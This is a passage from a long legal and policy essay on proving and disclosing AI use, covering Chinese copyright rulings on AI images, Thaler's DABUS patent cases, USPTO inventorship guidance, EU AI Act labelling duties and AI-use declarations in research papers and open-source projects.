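The seed is a number that fixes the model's random starting point. With the same model, prompts, settings and seed, Stable Diffusion will normally produce the same picture, so Li could repeat his result months later. He also had the original image file and could log in to the account where he had first posted it. The court accepted the re-creation "in the absence of contrary evidence", held that Li was the author, and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, a tenth of what Li had asked for.

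The video was good evidence that Li's settings produced the picture. It was weaker evidence that he had made the three earlier versions in February 2023, because he could have added those steps for the court. There is no sign that he did, but the court relied on the gradual adjustments as evidence of his "aesthetic choice and personal judgment", so the order of events mattered. Reproducing the picture also doesn't by itself show that Li controlled how it looked. When he lowered the seed by one, he got a different picture, and he could hardly have predicted how it would differ.

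Feng, a designer, was less successful in claiming copyright in images she made with Midjourney. In August 2023 she generated images of translucent butterfly-shaped chairs and posted them on social media with her prompts. A company approached her about a licence, the talks failed, and the defendants used her prompts to develop and sell a butterfly chair. The Zhangjiagang People's Court dismissed her claim on 19 March 2025, and she lost her appeal. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025), the court required clear documentation of the creative process, showing that she had used AI as a tool and had changed its first output through her own choices, for example by refining prompts or adjusting settings.

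Feng had not kept the original records. Zhang and Li (2026) report in *AI-generated Content* that she tried to re-create the images at the hearing, but the court did not accept the demonstration because the results differed so much from the originals. They think she lost because the records were missing. The lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge think the facts were against her, because she had typed a prompt and kept the first output unmodified. If they are right, a complete record would have proved the defendants' case. They contrast her with the claimant in their *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025), who had refined a Midjourney image in Photoshop and won.

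The failed re-creation is poor evidence either way. It does suggest that Feng's prompts left most of the design to Midjourney, as the court concluded. But an artist who had spent days on revisions might also fail to reproduce her picture because, as Zhang points out, the output depends on model updates and other settings as well as the prompt. She may not remember what she did. Participants in the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues made many mistakes after only a week, and the court decided Feng's case 19 months after she made the chairs.

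Another Beijing Internet Court ruling, reported later in 2025, went against the claimant. Zhou, a content creator, said he had generated a picture of a cat-shaped diamond pendant while working with a technology company, which kept using it after they parted. According to Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works*, the court required him to describe his creative thinking, his commands to the AI, and how he selected and modified the results, with supporting evidence. Zhou had no original records, and the court rejected the simulations he made during the lawsuit because they were not consistent or comparable with the original process. He also lost on appeal, according to China Trademark Agency's *Claiming Copyright for AI-Generated Images*.

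The same court had thus accepted one re-creation and rejected another, but the two decisions are consistent. Li's re-creation produced the disputed picture itself, which Zhou's apparently did not. Liu also couldn't say where she had found Li's picture or dispute how he had made it, whereas Zhou's former partner said that the two sides had chosen the material and written the prompts together. Even a perfect re-creation would not have settled who thought of the prompts, though dated messages or drafts from the time of the collaboration might have.

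### What a recording can prove

Zhang would make creation records a necessary part of any claim to a generated work. He worries about people who generate thousands of pictures from simple prompts, scatter them online and sue whoever uses one. Requiring records would make this harder to do. It also seems fair to ask claimants for them, since nobody else could have kept them.

The lack of a record may be only weak evidence against a claimant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people claim copyright in generated images and half of them really shaped theirs. Of those 100 genuine claimants, 30 kept a full record, and 3 of the other 100 produce a convincing fake. Then 30 of the 33 people with a record are genuine, or 91%. But 70 of the 167 without one are also genuine, or 42%, so a court that dismissed every claim without a record would dismiss 70 of the 100 genuine ones.

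If software kept records automatically and 90 of the genuine claimants had one, only 10 of the 107 people without a record would be genuine, and the rule would be much less harsh. This supports the Beijing court's recommendation, reported by Linklaters, that AI tools become better at tracing how users made things. Records are useful evidence only while fakes remain rare. If 30 of the 100 false claimants could fake a record in the original example, half of the 60 people with records would be genuine, so having one would not help the court identify genuine claimants.

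How hard a record is to fake depends on what it contains. A continuous recording like Keirsey's shows the order of the edits, the regions he marked, the prompts he used and the results he rejected. An examiner can compare the saved layers with the finished picture. The rejected results are particularly useful because they show that the person was making choices, which a final image and a list of prompts don't show.

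A screen recording doesn't show who was at the keyboard. A colleague, a hired freelancer or a program controlling the mouse could produce the same recording. This hardly mattered for *American Cheese*, because Invoke claimed authorship as Keirsey's employer, and any employee's creative choices would have supported that claim. It matters much more for an artist who claims a picture as her own, and the Office would have to rely on her word or look for other evidence, such as emails from the time.

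Applicants can also stage a recording. Keirsey's session was staged in the harmless sense that he made the picture to test the Office, but his choices were real. A dishonest applicant could generate a picture from one prompt, strip out the interesting parts, and film herself adding them back as if they had just occurred to her. She could also rehearse, or make several recordings and submit the one that looks most creative.

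*Artificial intelligence and copyright* (2025), by the French law firm DDG, advises companies to film the work or, more simply, to save prompts and outputs with time stamps, and names a start-up that sells the service. A time stamp can prove that a file existed by a certain date, which would have helped Feng and Zhou, but it can't prove how the file was made. A tamper-evident log reveals later alterations, but not whether the recorded process was staged from the start. The account history held by the software company is harder to fake, because it may include the one-prompt picture that the applicant left out of her film.

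Even an honest and complete recording doesn't establish how much human input authorship requires. Examiners at the US Copyright Office and judges in Zhangjiagang could watch the same ten-minute recording and disagree about whether the person was an author.

### The costs of keeping records

Feng's case shows the risk of disclosing prompts. She had published hers, the defendants used them, and the court held that the prompts had no copyright either, according to China Law Insight. In November 2025 the Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court reached the same conclusion about six sets of prompts for Midjourney illustrations in the style of the painter Alphonse Mucha, according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026). An artist who hands over her prompts to prove that she wrote them may therefore help a rival imitate her, and she may have no claim against him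 for using the text.

This makes Allen's refusal to reveal his prompts more understandable. Courts and copyright offices could reduce the risk by examining prompts in confidence. That would not have helped Feng, whose opponents had found her prompts on social media, but it would help someone who had kept their prompts private until the lawsuit.

Recording everything also intrudes on the artist's privacy. A screen recording may capture private messages, a client's unreleased designs and how long the artist spent away from her desk. An employer who collects such recordings to support copyright claims could also use them to monitor staff. Saved prompts and intermediate images expose less but document the process less completely.

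Patry doubts that many artists will have the tools and lawyers that Invoke had. Saving drafts is easy, but people have to know from the start that they may need them, and an amateur whose picture unexpectedly becomes popular probably won't have kept any. Automatic records help only if they last until they are needed. According to Invoke's *Hosted Service Discontinued*, the company closed its online service in October 2025, when its founders joined Adobe. This was eight months after it announced Provenance Records. The open-source version is still available, and customers who saved their image files should still have the embedded records, but anyone who had left the files on Invoke's servers may have lost both the images and the records.

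## Patent inventorship and the applicant who denied any human contribution

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, told copyright and patent offices that his machines had made a picture and two inventions by themselves, the opposite of what Allen and Keirsey told the Copyright Office. He wanted courts to decide whether the law protects such work. That gave him a reason to understate his own part, because a case about a man using a tool would not have raised the question. The Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind his lawsuits, argues that protection would encourage people to build and use creative AI.

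The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) recounts that Stephen Thaler applied in May 2019 to register the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed a program called the Creativity Machine as the author of the picture and himself as its owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". When the Copyright Office refused, he twice agreed that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship" and instead challenged the rule requiring a human author.

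He first argued when he sued that he was the author because he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". The trial judge held that he had waived this argument by not raising it with the Copyright Office first. On appeal he disputed the waiver in a single sentence, which the D.C. Circuit considered too little, so it decided only whether a machine can be the sole author. It held that a machine cannot, because much of the Copyright Act makes sense only for people, such as a term that runs for 70 years after the author's death. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026.

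Thaler may not have lost much by disclaiming authorship. The D.C. Circuit's remark that the author can be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence" sounds generous, but the Copyright Office refused Allen registration even though he had used 624 prompts. Thaler's patent applications had better prospects than his copyright claim.

### DABUS and the name on the form

In 2018 Thaler filed UK patent applications for a food container with a fractal wall and an emergency light beacon. He named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor of both. He said he had trained it only in general knowledge of the field, and that DABUS itself had recognised that the results were new.

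The UK Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in December 2023 because an inventor must be a person. It added that the outcome "might well have been different" if he had claimed to be an inventor using a sophisticated tool. Nobody had investigated whether DABUS worked alone, because the patent office accepts an applicant's account of the facts. According to ITPro's *AI cannot be the inventor of patents, UK court rules*, Lord Justice Birss, one of the judges in the earlier appeal, said that the problems would not have arisen if Thaler "was not such an obsessive" and had named himself as the inventor.

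Two days after the Supreme Court's ruling, Thaler named himself as the inventor on a related application. But he attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), a judge of the High Court of England and Wales held that the statement made his claim "obviously defective". Thaler replied that his view of the facts was the same and only his understanding of the law had changed. The judge pointed out that the Supreme Court had not changed what makes a person an inventor. The court refused him permission to appeal that November.

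Thaler complained that an applicant who named himself as inventor and didn't mention the AI would have met no objection. The judge agreed, as had the patent office's lawyer, who told the Supreme Court that the office does not even check whether a named inventor exists. Sahni had changed his account of what his app did, and the only consequence was refusal. Thaler still denied any human contribution and changed only the name on the form, and the office relied on that denial to reject the name.

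The German Federal Court of Justice was more accommodating. In the Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024), it ruled on four ways of describing the invention of the food container:

| What Thaler asked to file | Ruling |
|---|---|
| DABUS as inventor, care of Thaler | Refused, because an inventor must be a person |
| No inventor at all | Refused, because applicants must name one even if an AI found the invention |
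| Thaler as inventor, plus a sentence in the description that DABUS created the invention | Refused, because the sentence casts doubt on whether he is the inventor |
| Thaler as inventor, "which prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention" | Allowed |

Thaler did the same things under all four descriptions. The court allowed the fourth because it presents DABUS as a means he used, and held that the mention of AI was legally irrelevant. A German applicant can thus disclose AI use without losing the patent if she words the disclosure carefully.

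The court could be this lenient because German law requires less of an inventor. A human contribution is enough if it significantly influenced the overall success, even if it wasn't inventive. The judges left open whether merely owning the system would be enough. Citing sources from 2019 to 2023, they reasoned that no system searches for inventions without any human preparation or influence. This will probably remain true, since somebody has to set a system running, but it makes the threshold very easy to meet. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) reports an objection by another scholar, Kim, that the ruling turns the inventor's name into a legal fiction because any human can be named.

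In June 2025, a Swiss court held that Thaler was an inventor because he had supplied data and training and had recognised the result as an invention. His denial of inventorship may therefore be right under British law but wrong under Swiss law, even if every fact he gave was accurate.

### What an American inventor swears to

In the United States, Thaler lost his patent case in 2022, when a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* that an inventor must be a human being. The court did not decide when a person who uses AI counts as an inventor.

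Each inventor named on an American application must sign an oath or declaration that they believe they are an inventor, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) explains. A wilfully false declaration is punishable by up to five years in prison. Whether someone is an inventor depends on conception, which means forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be a particular solution, not a general goal or a research plan, and clear enough that anyone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research.

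Courts distinguish conceiving an invention from testing it. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), a drug company's scientists had the idea of using the compound AZT against HIV, and government scientists showed in laboratory tests that it worked against the virus. The court held that the government scientists were not inventors of most of the patents, because the company's scientists had completed the idea before the tests.

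The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has issued two sets of guidance on applying this to AI. In February 2024 it adopted the test for joint inventors, which asks whether each person made a significant contribution. An AI system could contribute as much as a human co-inventor, and the patent was still valid if each claim (a numbered statement of what the patent covers) had a significant contribution from at least one person. Designing a prompt to get a particular solution to a specific problem might count as a significant contribution, but merely recognising the value of the system's output did not.

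In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew that guidance. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) argues that the joint-inventor test can't apply to one person working with a machine, because a machine can't be a joint inventor. Under the new guidance, AI is a tool like laboratory equipment, and the only question is whether the person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense.

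Lawyers disagree about how much the new guidance changed. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call it "a significant policy shift", while Rich and Borella (2025) compare it to telling referees to emphasise different parts of the same rules. The new guidance is simpler but less helpful when the model supplies part of the central idea. If two people each think of half an invention, they are joint inventors and together have conceived all of it. If a person thinks of half and a model generates the rest, either the model's half counts as hers or nobody conceived the whole. The USPTO seems to favour counting it as hers, since it accepts that tools may "generate ideas", but it also requires the human to have conceived the invention.

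### The chemist's declaration

Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks an enzyme involved in a cancer. The model proposes a compound, she makes it, the tests go well, and she signs a declaration naming herself as the sole inventor.

Her declaration is hardest to defend if she typed only that request, received one complete structure, made it by a standard method and confirmed the predicted effect. She then contributed a goal and some testing, as the government scientists did with AZT, except that here no human had the idea before her. She could reply that the complete structure was in her mind as soon as she read it, and that a tool can't have conceived it before her. This reply would have failed under the 2024 guidance, but it is more plausible now because the USPTO asks whether the person "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", and she did.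 But that wording comes from cases about people who had worked out their inventions, and a court may well decide that reading an answer is different from working one out.

She would have a much stronger case if she had worked out from the enzyme's shape that the molecule needed a certain core, and had asked the model only which group to attach at one position. The law firm Nixon Peabody makes a similar distinction, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (商傳媒, 2026). The firm advises inventors to keep specific prompts that show the AI carrying out their instructions. If the prompt was as vague as "find every possible therapy in this cancer data", they need evidence of creative selection or testing afterwards.

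Her tests could also make her an inventor if they led her to change the compound. If the model's molecule proved toxic, and she worked out why and redesigned part of it, the redesigned molecule is her idea. But if the patent also claims the original molecule, that claim may have no human inventor. Nixon Peabody warns, based on a recent case, *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, that one such claim might invalidate the entire patent. The risk grows if her lawyer drafts the application with AI, because the program may add variants that neither of them had thought of. The USPTO has acknowledged that AI drafting can affect who the inventors are, according to Solve Intelligence's *USPTO’s Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

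The declaration is about her belief, so she can be wrong without lying. If she has read the new guidance and sincerely thinks that understanding the structure made her its inventor, her declaration is honest even if a court later disagrees. She is lying if she knows that the model did the inventing and signs because the company needs a human name. The wording of the declaration is the same in both cases. By the time she signs, she may also misremember whether the core idea was hers or the model's, like many participants in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues.

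### What applicants must say about AI

The November 2025 guidance does not require applicants to report AI use, and the USPTO presumes that the named inventors are the real ones. Solve Intelligence, which sells AI tools for patent lawyers, explains that American applicants have no general obligation to disclose AI use but must do so if it is material to patentability. The English judge in Thaler's case was wrong about the American rule when he suggested that Britain might require applicants to identify AI-generated inventions "as the USPTO has done".

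This exception is part of the duty of candour, which requires applicants to tell the USPTO anything they know that affects whether it should grant the patent. It covers the chemist who knows she did not conceive her compound. But if she believes she did, she will see nothing material to disclose, much as an artist who believes prompting made her the author leaves the copyright disclaimer empty.

According to Shchetynin and colleagues, most countries do not require applicants to explain how they made an invention, and the European Patent Office checks that the named inventor is human but not that this person is the real inventor. They also point out that an AI system left off the form can't go to court, as a human colleague could. A check on inventorship is therefore very unlikely until a competitor has a reason to attack the patent.

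Saying nothing about AI is also the cautious choice for an honest applicant. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document human contributions and "avoid naming AI systems in application materials". The advice is sensible, and the firm may mainly have meant that companies should not name AI as an inventor. But if a company follows it literally, it will have good internal records, and the public will learn nothing about its use of AI from the application.

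Nobody seems to have counted how many patent applicants in 2025 or 2026 used AI to invent, or how many mentioned it. Patent offices have no equivalent of the Copyright Office's 7,000 disclaimers because they don't ask applicants whether they used AI. *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, calls Thaler a "victim of his own honesty" and says others are "certainly" naming humans as the inventors of things AI created. That is very plausible given the incentives, but the post gives no example. According to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, in-house lawyers from Google and Meta have said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-drafted patents to human-drafted ones. This suggests that AI is already good at writing applications, but it doesn't show how often AI supplies the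 invention.

### Whether the existing duties are enough

The British government asked the public about AI inventorship in 2021, received 48 responses and kept the law as it was because it considered the existing rules sufficient. There is a good case for this, since an applicant who lies risks prosecution and the loss of the patent, and the owner of a successful drug has far more to lose than an artist whose registration fails. A rival who wants to sell the drug also has a strong reason to demand the laboratory notebooks and the prompts. Nixon Peabody expects defendants to argue often that a patent has no human inventor, and it advises companies to ask their staff about AI use before filing.

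Buyers could check inventorship even earlier. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that they should treat uncertainty about who made the invention as a separate risk and reduce the price accordingly. An inventor with good records would then earn more for her patent, even without a new rule. His need to argue for this suggests that it is not yet standard practice.

As with copyright, these checks do little about rights that are never tested in court, such as a patent whose owner only sends small firms letters demanding a licence fee. Invalidation also penalises honest mistakes. A copyright applicant can keep her registration if she did not know it was inaccurate, but a patent claim that no human conceived is invalid even if the chemist was sincere.

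If the application form asked about AI use, dishonest applicants would have to either disclose it or make a specific false statement, which is easier to prove than a false belief about conception. Honest applicants would have a reason to check their prompts while they still have them. They would answer more readily if a "yes" did not by itself put the patent at risk, as the German court ensured when it held that mentioning DABUS was legally irrelevant.

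## Disclosure of AI-written text: the EU exemption and researchers' declarations

Patent applicants usually don't have to disclose their use of AI, but since 2 August 2026 many publishers in the European Union have had to label AI-written text. Article 50(4) of the AI Act covers AI-generated or AI-altered text published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The publisher doesn't have to label the text if it has gone through "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

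The duty covers much more than newspapers. In its July guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) lists a weather institute's storm warning, a listed company's report to investors and a lifestyle website's comparison of diets as examples. The duty does not cover fantasy novels, most advertisements or a consultant's advice to a client. The amendments that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems also gave makers of existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, but gave publishers no extra time.

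### What counts as review, and what publishers must record

The European Commission interprets the exemption more strictly than the Act's literal wording, which might cover an editor who glances at an article before posting it. It takes human review to mean a "deliberate examination of the substance" by someone who knows the subject, which must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. Correcting the grammar, having an editorial policy or giving "cursory editorial approval" isn't enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

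A publisher who leaves off the label therefore implies that somebody checked the facts. The first draft of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50, would have required signatories to keep some evidence of this. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed that they record the date someone reviewed and approved a text, and a reference to the final approved version.

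In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists called this an "unacceptable formalisation and documentation obligation of editorial processes". They feared that governments would use the records to supervise editorial decisions indirectly. They also argued that media outlets are already legally responsible for what they publish, so the law should presume that they control it.

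The unions' concern about officials who want to know how an editor handled a story seems reasonable, but a date and a file name would probably have revealed little about that. They would also have proved little, because an editor who only skims 200 articles can still record a date for each.

The European Commission (2026) dropped both items from the second draft in March. Under the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (European Commission, 2026), media companies already subject to editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that names the person with editorial responsibility and describes the measures and staff they use for review, but they don't have to document individual reviews. According to the Commission, about 190 organisations had signed the code, which also covers AI developers, by the end of July. Signing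 isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, but authorities will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, so a signatory may never have to show that anyone checked a particular article.

### Two hundred articles a day

Suppose a news site publishes 200 AI-written items a day about council meetings, storms and company results. An editor skims each one for 30 seconds, which takes 100 minutes a day, and the site claims the exemption for all of them. Reviewing them properly, with 15 minutes of fact-checking each, would take 50 hours a day, the work of more than six full-time editors. At an assumed wage of €40 an hour, that would cost €2,000 a day, compared with about €67 for skimming.

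The site could also comply by labelling the items, so its gain from a false claim depends on the cost of checking or labelling, whichever is cheaper. If labels would cost it €500 a day in lost readers and advertising, labelling is cheaper than checking, and the false claim saves about €433 a day, or €158,000 a year. If readers didn't mind the labels, the site would gain nothing by claiming the exemption falsely. It could also have its editor spend the whole day fact-checking about 30 of the most important items and label the other 170.

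Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A site with a turnover of €5 million would risk at most €150,000, slightly less than it saved in a year. The fine alone would not deter it from a year of false claims, even if it were certain to be caught and pay the maximum. A large publisher could be fined €15 million or more.

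The editor may sincerely think her skimming counts as review, since the Act doesn't define "review" and she did look at every item. The site's managers may think so too if they have only read the policy. An authority that asks for the policy will get a document that names a responsible person.

The staffing overview is more useful because an inspector can use it to estimate how long editors have for each item, without seeing confidential editorial material. One editor who handles 200 items in an eight-hour day has at most 2.4 minutes for each. A dishonest site could list reporters who rarely review anything, so the inspector should also check the facts in a sample of published items. If many contain errors that a phone call or a look at the council's minutes would have caught, probably nobody checked them.

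### What computer scientists declare

Research conferences also rely on people to report their own use of AI, and the declarations are often public. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, examined 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. They used a language model to find and classify the declarations, and checked samples of its output against human judgments. Researchers declared some use of AI in 64% of the ICLR papers and 40% of the EMNLP papers.

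ICLR encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use, whereas EMNLP let them disclose it in the text or in a submission checklist. This may explain some of the difference, but the ICLR sample is also more recent and includes rejected and withdrawn papers.

Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it is to disclose AI use for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 (no need) to 5 (always necessary). The tasks they thought most in need of disclosure rarely appeared in the declarations:

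| What AI did | Need to disclose (1 to 5) | Share of ICLR declarations | Share of EMNLP declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translated the paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Wrote or edited code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Edited the paper for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

This is not good evidence that authors hide the more serious uses. Far more of them probably polish their English with AI than generate data with it. The respondents also volunteered for a survey about disclosure, so they may care about disclosure more than their colleagues do.

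The answers also depended on how much the human had done. The average rating rose by 0.49 points if the AI supplied most of the work and the author supervised it loosely, and fell by 0.44 if the author supplied most of the work and checked the output closely. Many researchers seem to apply an informal threshold for human involvement even where the conference's rule has none. This makes sincere under-reporting likely, because authors who overestimate their own part, as people did in the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, will see less need to disclose.

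Conference policies give researchers little guidance on what to declare. Of the 65 leading computer science conferences that Mohapatra and Pruthi checked, 35 had a disclosure policy, and most of those 35 borrowed theirs from one of four professional societies. None of the four societies specifies what details a declaration should contain.

One declaration appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It states that a language model only improved the wording and had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. Mohapatra and Pruthi ruled out shared authors as the explanation, and the AI text detector Pangram classified the statement as AI-generated. Some authors presumably asked a chatbot to write their disclosure, or copied one that somebody else had generated. Authors who paste in a ready-made statement may not have considered whether it is accurate. It may still be true of all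 95 papers, and the 95 copies make up less than 1% of the ICLR declarations.

### Estimating what is missing

If nobody declares AI use falsely, the share of AI-assisted research papers that fail to declare it is 1 − d/u, where d is the share of all papers that declare AI use and u is the share that used it. The same formula applies to copyright applicants who fail to disclaim AI material. At ICLR, d was 64%, so the share of AI-assisted papers that didn't declare it was at most 36%, if every paper used AI, and 20% if 80% did. For EMNLP, the figures are 60% and 50%. These calculations treat any declaration as complete, so they don't count an author who declares that AI polished her text but omits that it also proposed the hypothesis.

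Researchers can estimate u by running a detector on the papers, but they have to correct for its errors. Let m be the share of papers it flags, s the share of AI-written papers it catches, and f the share of human-written papers it flags by mistake. Then

u = (m − f) / (s − f)

In a hypothetical example, a detector flags 45% of papers and catches 80% of the AI-written ones. If it wrongly flags 5% of human-written papers (f), the share of papers written with AI (u) is about 53%. If 40% of papers declare AI use, a quarter of the AI-written papers did not declare it. If f is 15% instead, u falls to 46% and the undeclared share to 13%. Underestimating f by ten percentage points therefore nearly doubles the apparent rate of nondisclosure.

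*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) cites studies from 2023 in which the best detectors were often less than 80% accurate and performed unevenly across languages and on paraphrased text. Those results are too old to describe current detectors, but writing models have also become much better since then. Anyone who compares detected with declared use should test the detector on recent papers for which AI use is known, including papers by second-language writers.

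Even a perfect text detector would measure something different from what many policies ask authors to declare. It might flag a paper in which AI only reworded the sentences, which many of the surveyed researchers consider hardly worth disclosing, but it would miss one in which AI suggested the central idea and a human wrote every word. The philosopher Michele Loi (2026) writes in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* that in his field, AI help with developing an argument "leaves no forensic trace" that a reviewer or editor could identify.

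### What people lose by disclosing

Whether a false claim was worthwhile for the news site depended on how much a label would harm it. Experiments suggest that disclosure often does harm those who disclose. Wu and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which customers responded similarly to human and chatbot sales agents until they learned which was the chatbot. Purchases then fell significantly. In experiments by Brüns and Meißner (2024), people thought less of brands that disclosed using generative AI, particularly if AI had fully replaced human work. The reaction was milder when the brand presented AI as an assistant. Loi also cites Schilke and Reimann (2025) to support his claim that researchers face penalties for being open about AI.

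The evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of voice cloning in which disclosure did not always reduce trust. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe an experiment on research summaries by Akpinar and colleagues (2026). Readers who saw no declaration speculated about who had written the text, and a declaration increased their trust in it. Readers rated summaries presented as written by a human and edited by AI highest for clarity, and those presented as entirely AI-written lowest for quality and trust.

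An author who wants to look honest and competent therefore does best to say that she wrote the paper and used AI to polish it. Nearly all the ICLR declarations mention polishing, and about half list tasks that AI did not do. Most of these declarations may well be accurate, since polishing is a very common use of AI, but an author who had used it more heavily would have good reason to say the same.

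Loi explains how she could understate her use of AI without lying. Terms such as "substantial assistance" have no clear boundary, so she can choose the reading that suits her. If she explored the argument with a chatbot for weeks and then rewrote everything, she may remember the chatbot's contribution as scaffolding that she later removed. She may conclude that she used it very little because she compares herself with someone who accepts whatever the model writes, rather than with someone who works alone. Or she may write that she "consulted" AI tools, which is vague enough to cover almost any use.

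Loi offers these as plausible mechanisms but doesn't measure them. He also argues, while acknowledging that he has no data, that under-reporting is worst for the most important papers because their authors have the most reputation at stake. This seems likely when an author expects a paper to be important to her career, but Loi himself says authors often can't predict which papers will matter. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers that points to less calculating reasons for not disclosing AI use. People had decided for themselves that their use was appropriate, or thought it had become normal.

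### When a disclosure rule pays for a platform

Wu and colleagues model whether creators disclose or conceal their use of AI on a platform such as YouTube, where viewers value a video less if it has an AI label. If the platform detects concealed AI use, it penalises the creator, and viewers distrust the creator further.

A simplified version of the choice leaves out most of their model. Let D be what the label costs the creator, K the extra loss if the platform catches her concealing AI use, and β the chance that it does. If she is caught, her video gets the label anyway, so concealment pays when

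D > β × (D + K)

With invented values of D = 200 and K = 400, she conceals if the chance of detection is below one in three. Doubling K to 800 lowers that threshold to one in five, so a platform with a poor detector can compensate with heavier penalties. But these also hurt honest creators whom the detector wrongly accuses.

In the full model, a disclosure rule is best for the platform only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheaper to make. If AI content is poor, the rule mostly discourages creators from using AI and does little to improve what viewers see. If it is very good, the rule discourages creators from using a tool that would have improved their videos. As AI improves, the platform should move from strict deterrence to partial screening, and eventually stop enforcing the rule. Creators as a group earn less under disclosure even where the platform earns more, because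 they bear the cost of the labels.

These results are about profit, and a legislature may want people to know who wrote the news even if nobody earns more from it. They also depend on viewers continuing to rate AI content lower because of its label. If viewers judged videos only by their quality, D would fall to zero and creators would have no reason to conceal their use of AI. But the model explains why a platform might drop its disclosure rule as AI content improves, just when viewers find it hardest to recognise such content without a label.

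### Disclosure or responsibility for the result

Open-source software projects accept code from strangers, and with AI, writing code now takes much less effort than reviewing it. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked at 1,000 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found 118 with an AI policy for contributors. They report that 60 of these require disclosure, but that count includes Electron, which only "encourage[s]" it. Several policies use words like "significant" or "meaningfully" to say when contributors should disclose, which leaves contributors the same room for interpretation that Loi describes.

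Of the 118 policies, 88 require a human in the loop, which usually means that the contributor must review and understand the code and answer for it. The database project ClickHouse tells contributors that they needn't disclose AI use because AI is a normal tool, like a keyboard. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of 67 projects and communities with rules on AI contributions, found that some reaffirm their ordinary quality standards instead of writing special rules for AI.

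There is a good case for replacing disclosure with responsibility for the result. A disclosure rule that nobody can enforce penalises honest people, who lose some of their readers' trust while those who conceal AI use keep it. Mohapatra and Pruthi worry that a researcher who declares AI translation may reveal to reviewers that she isn't a native speaker, and they suggest hiding such declarations during review. Boilerplate declarations also waste time. Responsibility is easier to test, at least for software. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, expect contributors to be able to explain every line they submit, and can question anyone who seems unable to.

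Supporters of disclosure can reply that many people comply even when enforcement is weak, as most ICLR authors apparently did. Reviewers can use a declaration to decide where to look more carefully. It can also protect an honest author, because if someone later accuses her of breaking the rules on the basis of a detector's result, she can point to her earlier declaration. Loi adds that scholars in ethics disagree about whether only the quality of an argument matters or whether the author must have worked it out herself, so readers need to know how she wrote it. AI models drafted passages of his own paper under his direction, so he archived a full record of the process. The models also drafted the record under his direction, so readers who want to know how much he contributed still have to trust him to some extent.

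Relying on the author's responsibility works best when the recipient can judge the work before it does harm. A software maintainer, for example, can test code and reject it. A reviewer can see that a paragraph is clear without knowing who edited it, but may not be able to tell from a table that a model invented the data. It therefore makes sense to require disclosure of synthetic data and leave language editing to the author's responsibility, which is close to what Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend.

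Readers of the news site are in a weaker position than either of them. They can't question the editor before they read an article, and most won't check what the council decided. Article 50(4) sensibly requires that somebody review the text before a publisher can take responsibility for it instead of disclosing the use of AI. But the code doesn't require publishers to record individual reviews, so readers may have to take the publisher's word that a review took place.

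## "Solely automated" decisions in EU law: Uber, Ola and SCHUFA

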